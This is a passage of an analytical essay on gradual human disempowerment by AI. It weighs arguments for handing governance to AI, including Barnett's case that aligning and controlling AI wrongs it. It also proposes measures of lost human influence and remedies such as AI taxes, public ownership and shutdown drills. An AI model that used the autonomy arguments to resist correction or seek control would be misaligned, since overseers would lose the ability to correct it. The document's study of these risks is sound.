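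Critch and Davidson probably disagree. Davidson considers something else ten times as likely as total disempowerment, so total disempowerment can have at most about a 9 per cent chance. Critch's 50 per cent may include some misaligned AI, but Critch says that making AI obedient would not solve the problem. Davidson expects people with honest advisers to stop before they lose everything, whereas Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to accept what is happening and gain power by going along with it, until machines replace them too.

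## Would handing over control be a bad thing?

Some people may accept these changes because they think machines would govern better. Even if they are right, handing over control could still be wrong. Suppose a man secretly takes over his aunt's savings, invests them far better than she did and gives half the profit to a hospital. She is richer and the hospital treats more patients, but he has still wronged her. People who argue about gradual disempowerment often confuse three questions that this example separates: whether people would be worse off, whether anyone would wrong them, and whether the future would contain less of value.

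Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides the possible losses in a similar way. Incapacitation means people can no longer build a good life, domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over them, and disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Bales is writing about AI systems that seize power, but each of these losses could also happen gradually. Bales mostly leaves open whether they would be bad, and points out that it matters whether a cruel dictator or a democracy loses control of a society.

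### Why people might want to hand over

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to treat any handover as a loss. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks that trustworthy AI, if developers can build it, could be much better on all three counts. Refusing its help could then be "a grave mistake". People would make almost none of the decisions, which seems good to him because what matters is whether decisions are good for people or match what they would have wanted. He suggests that a handover could increase people's effective control, presumably because they would achieve more of their aims.

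Some of the benefits would go to people whom human officials treat badly. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, warns against government that relies on algorithms, but accepts that algorithms can find tax evasion an understaffed agency would miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from people in the majority, who can rely on human officials to favour them. Danaher replies that programmers can build their own prejudices into a system, though he thinks careful design could reduce the problem.

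Davidson compares leaving big decisions to people with letting a ten-year-old make them. The comparison supports handing over decisions, but not permanently. Parents have authority over a child only until she grows up, and a court can take her away from them if they abuse it.

### If machines have interests too

Davidson asks what is good for people, while Barnett (2025) asks what is good for everyone, including AI systems if they have minds that matter morally. Barnett's essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people lose most of their share of wealth, status and decision-making but keep their rights and don't become poor. Barnett compares the peaceful kind to what happened to the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance within a century or two of the Industrial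 Revolution. Many aristocrats still grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

On this view, it should not matter whether a mind runs on silicon or living cells. Parents let their children become independent and sometimes powerful, so people would need a reason to refuse the same freedom to an AI with an adult's mental capacities. Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite her preferences whenever she wants something else. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks much alignment research treats AI in a very similar way.

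If AI systems have moral status, human control of them could be wrong. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that designing such systems to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related point that controlling oneself is usually good but controlling others, as slave owners did, is not.

Nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, or preferences that matter. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI might act intelligently and feel nothing, in which case people could give up their influence for nobody's benefit. Another doubted that the systems' preferences would be their own, since they come from training. For example, if the law gave Claude rights, Anthropic could ask Claude to sign them away, and Claude might agree because of how it was trained.

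Even if AI systems have interests, the argument supports a claim to freedom, not a claim to rule. A child who grows up gains a vote and the right to run her own life, but not the right to run the country. Giving AI systems equal votes could still hand them control, because they could copy themselves and soon outnumber people. But people could stay in charge and still free AI systems and share wealth with them. An impartial judge should therefore compare a future that AI systems control with one that people control and choose to share. The case for handing over control is strong only if people would share very little.

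### Kindly masters

People who live well only because someone powerful is kind to them can lose everything if the kindness stops. In the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome, they are unfree even while the kindness lasts. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) explains why by comparing three accounts of a free choice.

Thomas Hobbes held that people are unfree only if something stops them from doing what they want. On this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin avoided this result by requiring every option to be open, including those nobody wants to take. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to close an option at will. A slave is therefore unfree even if a kindly master lets him do as he likes every day. Pettit says much the same of a worker whose employer can dismiss her whenever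 he wants.

By this standard, a governing AI that nobody could overrule would make people unfree however well it treated them. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the standard. They hold that unused power reduces other people's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. If they are right, an extremely reliable AI would take away very little freedom.

It is also unclear whether an AI could be a master at all, because Pettit thinks only another agent can dominate someone. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms might protect people from domination better than officials do. Algorithms have no will of their own, they leave less to officials' discretion, and they don't get hungry or lose their temper. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan,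 customers must be able to challenge the decision, or the algorithm may simply carry out the will of its creators. Hamilton thinks social media companies already dominate people in this way, because their algorithms influence users who can't hold them to account.

This defence of handing over control is hard to reconcile with Barnett's. An AI can't be anyone's master if it has no will of its own, but then it probably has no interests that an impartial judge should count. If it does have goals of its own, it might deserve freedom, but it could also be a master.

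### Decisions that people did not make

A decision can be good for people and still not be theirs. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a library, and an AI correctly predicts that the residents would be equally happy with both. It chooses the pool, so the residents never have the debate in which some of them would have changed their minds about what kind of town they wanted. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot can disempower a user by substituting its value judgments for hers, even if its advice is well-intentioned. The town's AI could try to predict how the residents would vote after a debate, but if it did this for every decision, they would get less and less practice in working out what they valued.

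Danaher's objection is about legitimacy, which is what gives a government the right to make people obey its decisions. He thinks legitimacy requires both good results and a process that people can take part in and understand. He compares government by algorithm to an Amazon warehouse in which software puts each item wherever there is space. The system wastes less, and the workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without its directions. Similarly, citizens might know that a program picks out likely tax evaders without knowing why it picked a particular person. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors the program uses.

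Danaher doubts that giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, as Davidson suggests, would be enough. Companies and governments would still have far more data, and citizens would have to trust whoever built the assistants. His deeper objection is that citizens could get the right answer from an assistant without following the reasoning, as people do with calculators. Expecting them to follow it is a demanding standard, since few voters today understand how their government sets interest rates. Danaher admits that people already defer to experts, but he sees this as a compromise to improve on where possible. He concludes only that people should be sure they can live with what they give up, not that governments should abandon algorithms.

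### A society that never takes control back

Imagine a rich and peaceful country where AI systems have chosen every policy for 50 years without a serious mistake. The citizens can take back control at any time by majority vote, and the systems would obey the result, but no such vote has ever passed. Independent journalists report on what the systems do, and the citizens have kept enough trained officials to govern without the systems.

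Davidson would presumably approve, since the citizens are doing well and might do worse by themselves. Pettit's theory supports a more qualified verdict. The citizens can dismiss the systems, so they are not in the slave's position, but Pettit asks for more than one all-or-nothing vote. He wants people to be able to contest particular decisions in the courts and the media. He also proposes a "tough-luck test", which requires that people who dislike a decision have reason to think they were merely unlucky, not that the government was hostile or indifferent to them. If the systems treated a tenth of the population badly, that minority would be too small to win a vote to remove them. Danaher would object if the citizens couldn't follow the reasons for the policies, whatever they were free to vote for.

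The citizens may never take control back because they are content, but after 50 years of machine-made culture, they may also be unable to imagine governing themselves. Their contentment can't show that they are free, for the same reason the prisoner's can't.

Suppose that the power to take control back disappears overnight, while everything else, including policies and incomes, stays the same. On Hobbes's account hardly anybody is less free, because hardly anybody wanted to use the power. On Berlin's account people are less free because they have lost an option, whether or not they wanted to use it. Pettit's verdict changes most, because people can now live as they like only while the systems let them. Danaher's complaint about understanding still applies, but citizens have also lost their last means of taking part.

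Whether someone who cares only about how well people live should mind handing over control depends on how reliable the systems are, and for how long. Suppose that the systems have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of going badly wrong, and that citizens who can take control back need ten years to notice and repair the damage. Suppose also that about once a century, voters mistakenly dismiss systems that are working well, and govern themselves less well for ten years before changing their minds.

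| Average time spent under | First 100 years | First 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Failed AI systems, if people can't take control back | 5 years | 368 years |
| Failed AI systems, if people can | 1 year | 9 years |
| Worse human government, if people can | 9 years | 90 years |

Over one century, people might reasonably give up the power. Keeping it spares them about four years of failed AI government but adds about nine years of their own mistakes, so it is worth keeping only if the failed systems would be more than about twice as bad as human government. Over a thousand years, giving it up is far worse than keeping it. Because Davidson cares about results, he should therefore also object to a permanent handover, unless he is certain that the systems can't fail. Fifty years without a failure would not justify that certainty, because systems with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would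 last that long about 95 per cent of the time.

Barnett's argument gives people less reason to hand over control permanently. If AI systems have lives worth living, that remains true when people can vote them out of government. The systems might prefer to rule permanently, but voters don't wrong a prime minister by dismissing her, as they would by killing her. People could similarly keep the power to take back the government and still let AI systems own property and pursue their own goals. Barnett also recommends extending freedom to AI systems cautiously and in stages, because they are so unfamiliar. This would offer little protection if people couldn't reverse a stage that went badly.

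The citizens might choose to give up the power. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking the drinks cupboard, and voters who distrusted their own judgement might want something similar. But unlike the alcoholic, who restricts only himself, voters who gave up control permanently would also bind their grandchildren, who had never agreed to it.

Permanence can be good. Few people would want a majority to be able to bring back slavery, and Pettit himself thinks that citizens' equal share in political power should be effectively impossible to amend. Protecting that share preserves people's ability to change other things, whereas a permanent handover removes it. A reversible arrangement can also be unacceptable. Australia's government could have ended Robodebt at any time, but the scheme wronged hundreds of thousands of people before the government stopped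 it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts delegation as an existential catastrophe only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. That could happen without anybody abolishing the vote. Trained officials would retire without successors, and eventually the citizens' right to take back control might become as much a formality as the British monarch's right to refuse a bill.

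## How could the loss be measured and slowed?

A ministry whose trained officials retire without successors may still do well on every figure it publishes. It may pay claims faster and receive fewer complaints, and the minister may still sign the rules. Governments mostly measure output, comfort and formal rights, and all three can improve while people's influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a society serves people. Nobody has a healthy economy or culture to compare others with, the way a doctor compares a patient's temperature with a normal one.

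### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

They nevertheless propose things to measure. The table sets the main ones beside the nearest data available in late 2026.

| Indicator | Data in 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official figure | Cheap AI can do a lot of work for a tiny share |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Surveys of whether firms use AI | A signature makes a decision look human |
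| AI spending that nobody supervises | Companies' private records | Unread approvals count as supervision |
| Wealth of AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Share prices, industry accounts | Prices can soar while the same people decide |
| Share of popular content that people made | Counts from a few services, such as Deezer | Uploads greatly overstate what people play |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Surveys, companies' studies of their own users | Lonely people may turn to AI, or AI may make them lonely |
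| AI's power to persuade and move people | Experiments | Ability is not the same as use |
| Complexity of legislation | Counts of words and rules | A short law can hand everything to a machine |
| AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security | Agencies' lists of uses, with little on security | One use may cover ten decisions or ten million |
| Whether voting and protest change outcomes | Academic studies of policy and opinion | Something else may have shaped the opinions |

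A low AI share of GDP could be falsely reassuring. If AI did half of a country's work at a hundredth of what people charge for the other half, it would account for only about 1 per cent of the country's spending on work. Under the international standard for national accounts, revised in 2025, countries should report AI separately from other software, but this will measure investment in AI, not the work it does.

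It is also getting harder to separate human cultural work from machine work. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win business with work that departs from human values, culture could drift even while every song and article is still credited to a person.

Counting the words in laws has a similar flaw. A law that tells the ministry to pay each claimant whatever the system calculates is short and easy to understand, but it leaves Parliament nothing to decide.

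Political scientists have tried to measure whether citizens get their way. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government action on 1,779 proposals. After accounting for the views of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich had agreed on nearly nine in ten of the proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the disagreements. If experts can't settle how much influence voters had a generation ago, they will struggle to detect a small decline now. Comparing policy with opinion would also miss a loss of influence if machine-made culture led people to want whatever the government was already doing, because the two would still match.

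### Influence now and the chance of keeping it

Most of these indicators describe how much influence people have today. Sienicki and Sienicki separate this from the chance that people will lose it permanently. They write H_agency(t) for effective human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). F is a hazardous process, such as decades of growing delegation, and E_agency is the permanent loss of meaningful influence. The probability of avoiding that loss, given the process, is

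Q_agency = P(not E_agency | F)

so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency. Two imaginary societies, with invented numbers, show why the difference matters.

| | H_agency today | Q_agency over 50 years | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0.4 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Society B | 0.8 | 0.60 | 40% |

In society A, AI systems make most public decisions, but citizens can dismiss them and trained officials practise the work. In society B, people still make most decisions, but they aren't training successors and are signing contracts they can't leave. B has twice as much human influence today but is eight times as likely to lose it permanently. A government that tracked only H_agency, which measures current human influence, would wrongly conclude that A was in more danger.

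Nobody knows how to measure H_agency or Q_agency well. Sienicki and Sienicki offer H_agency as shorthand rather than a calibrated scale, and it doesn't show who holds the influence. Q_agency means little without a stated time period, because at a constant rate of risk, society A's 95 per cent over 50 years falls to 60 per cent over 500.

### A test for one institution

A single institution could at least test whether it can still take decisions back from automated systems. The test below is only an illustration, and nobody has checked whether passing it predicts anything.

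1. Could the institution reverse an AI decision? Staff pick a decision that someone has challenged, reverse it, and record how long this takes.
2. Could it run for a month without the system? One office switches the system off and tries.
3. Can it name a person able to refuse? The name counts only if that person has refused something in the past year and kept the job.

A welfare ministry might be able to reverse a decision in two days and name an official who sent back a rule change in the spring, but have to stop paying claims within a week of switching off its automated system. It would then know that it needs to rebuild its ability to pay claims without the system.

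In May 2021, criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service, forcing something like the month-long shutdown. Hospitals cancelled many appointments, but staff still knew how to do the work, so they went back to pen and paper and kept treating patients during the four months it took to restore the systems.

A planned drill could be much smaller. If an office that handles 2 per cent of claims worked by hand for one month a year, at 20 times the usual cost per claim, the ministry's annual processing bill would rise by about 3 per cent. Keeping the staff trained for the other 11 months would add to that. Managers might also prepare so thoroughly that the drill proved little. And if Sahoo is right that governments neglect slow problems whenever a crisis arrives, the drill would be among the first things a busy ministry cancelled.

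### Limits on what AI may own and decide

Good measurements would only help people detect the problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest many remedies but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also say nobody has a compelling picture of a society where highly capable AI does much of the work and people keep real influence, so it is unclear what a plan should aim for.

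The most direct remedy is to forbid some kinds of delegation. Laws can reserve decisions for people, as human-oversight rules try to do. They can also stop AI systems from owning property and trading for themselves, which would prevent AI-run entities from accumulating more capital than people. But these bans forgo whatever the systems would have produced, which gives firms a reason to evade them.

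Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, but these may not prevent much. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up an American company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would allow this. A simpler way around the laws is to keep a human owner who never intervenes, so that she legally owns the property while the software decides what to do with it.

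### Taxes on AI

Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue, partly to support people and partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. A subsidy could pay the wholesaler to train buyers it doesn't yet need, which would preserve skills it has no competitive reason to keep.

The American government now collects little money from AI. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Five larger companies that sell computing power or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali's options for taxing AI range from a charge on data centres' electricity to a tax on layoffs.

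*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would owe 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The firms that rent out computing power would check the token count. Each country would tax the tokens used there, so poor countries that host no models would also collect revenue. The proposal does not settle how to tax customers who run models on their own computers, and the countries with the leading AI companies might block it.

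Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses to avoid discouraging investment. The wholesaler would then pay nothing on its purchasing system, so the tax would not slow delegation there.

Even a tax on business use would be unlikely to replace taxes on wages, because software is cheap. Suppose a worker costs a firm $60,000 a year, of which the government collects $15,000, and an AI system does the same job for $3,000. A 10 per cent token tax would raise $300, and recovering the $15,000 would require a rate of 500 per cent. A tax on profits would recover more. At the American rate of 21 per cent, the firm would owe about $12,000 on the $57,000 it saved, unless competition forced it to pass the saving on to customers or it moved its profits abroad.

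Irwin and colleagues share the worry that governments that depend on AI revenue will neglect their citizens, and they want legislators to act before that happens. But a successful tax on AI would also make the government depend on AI revenue, so how it spends the money might matter as much as how it raises it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an American proposal to spend the revenue from a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. People in those jobs would depend on the state for their pay, but unlike people who only received cash payments, they would still be doing work that others need.

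### Shares for everyone

Another way to spread the gains is to give the public a share of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take half the stock of the biggest AI firms in a one-time tax and put it in a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). In a survey reported in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026), 69 per cent of respondents supported such a transfer.

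The companies have offered less. OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Anthropic said in October that it would commit 5 per cent to a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the possible value of that stake at around $70 billion. A fund of that size that paid out 4 per cent a year could give each American about $8 annually. At the same valuation and payout rate, a fund holding half the company could give each about $80. Such payments would not come close to replacing a wage unless the companies grew enormously.

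A fund can also hold valuable shares and pay out very little. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation has since promised $1 billion. Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, so it will be exempt from the rule that foundations pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that the companies had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries.

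Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce employment overall. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that payment depends on the annual budget, so residents have no secure claim to the money. They received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

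Public ownership could also weaken regulation. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government a reason never to let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want this protection. Both concerns are reasonable, because a government that ordered an AI company to switch off a system would cut its own citizens' dividends.

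### AI delegates and faster democracy

Kulveit and colleagues also want people to have more influence. One idea is an AI delegate that argues for a person's interests in negotiations and consultations that move too fast for her to keep up with. A claimant's delegate could respond to every draft rule the ministry published, although she would get less practice at politics.

The delegate would have to know what she wanted. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model's answers matched theirs 85 per cent as well as their own did when they retook the survey two weeks later. This is a good result for a survey, but in a vote it matters which side the mistakes favour. Suppose 51 per cent of people support a measure. If delegates get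 10 per cent of votes wrong on each side, recorded support falls to 50.8 per cent and the measure still passes. If they get 2 per cent of supporters' votes wrong and none of opponents', it falls to 49.98 per cent and the measure fails. A few companies would probably supply nearly all the delegates, so mistakes that favour one side are a serious risk.

AI can also help people deliberate for themselves. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system that drafts statements meant to win support across a small group. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended up less divided. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them discussed online scams in small groups with the help of AI. By July, parliament had passed a law requiring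 platforms to verify advertisers, as participants had recommended. So democratic procedures can be fast, at least on a problem that bothers nearly everyone.

Speed does not protect voters' opinions from whatever is shaping culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, with distorted values leading to bad politics, weak regulation and faster adoption of AI. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, but this is more doubtful than the paper suggests. When researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes barely changed.

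### Law that people can read

Requiring laws and official decisions to be understandable would help claimants see when a decision was wrong. Parliament could require each benefit rule to pass a test in which ordinary people apply it to ten cases and get most of them right. A formula with 400 variables would fail. Some claimants would lose out, because a simple rule can't allow for as many circumstances as a complicated one.

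The United States has tried a mild version with the Plain Writing Act of 2010, which requires federal agencies to write clearly but exempts regulations and doesn't let anyone sue an agency that ignores it. A rule for AI could fail in much the same way if the ministry published a readable summary but kept paying by the formula. To prevent this, the law would have to make the readable text binding, so that a claimant would win whenever the system departed from it.

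### Why one country may fall behind

A country that adopts costly limits alone may lose ground to the others. Suppose ten countries start with equal economies. Nine limit delegation and grow by 2 per cent a year, while the tenth sets no limits and grows by 8 per cent. In the thirty-ninth year, the tenth country's economy overtakes the other nine combined. It can then outspend them on weapons and set the terms on which they trade. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which the most powerful economies belong to the countries whose people have lost the most influence.

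A gap of six percentage points is large, but some precautions would reduce growth far less. Keeping a few hundred officials practised in their work, for example, would barely affect it. Countries with big markets can also apply their rules to imports, as the European Union now does with a carbon charge on goods such as steel. A rule requiring human approval would be harder to enforce this way, because inspectors can estimate the carbon emitted in making a steel beam but can't tell from the beam whether a person approved the order for it.

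Agreements between countries would remove much of the disadvantage, and international efforts to pace AI development might too. Fujimoto and Benz explain that AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, its infrastructure is less distinctive, and it can change while diplomats are still negotiating. They discuss confidence-building measures, under which rivals share information without accepting limits, and propose research into monitoring the computing power that armed forces use. Such monitoring might show how much AI an army runs, but it wouldn't measure how much decision-making is still left to officers.

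Governments could start by exchanging the results of shutdown drills in their civilian ministries, which would have almost no effect on their economic growth. Armies would be much less willing to share their results, since an enemy could learn from a failed drill which system to attack.
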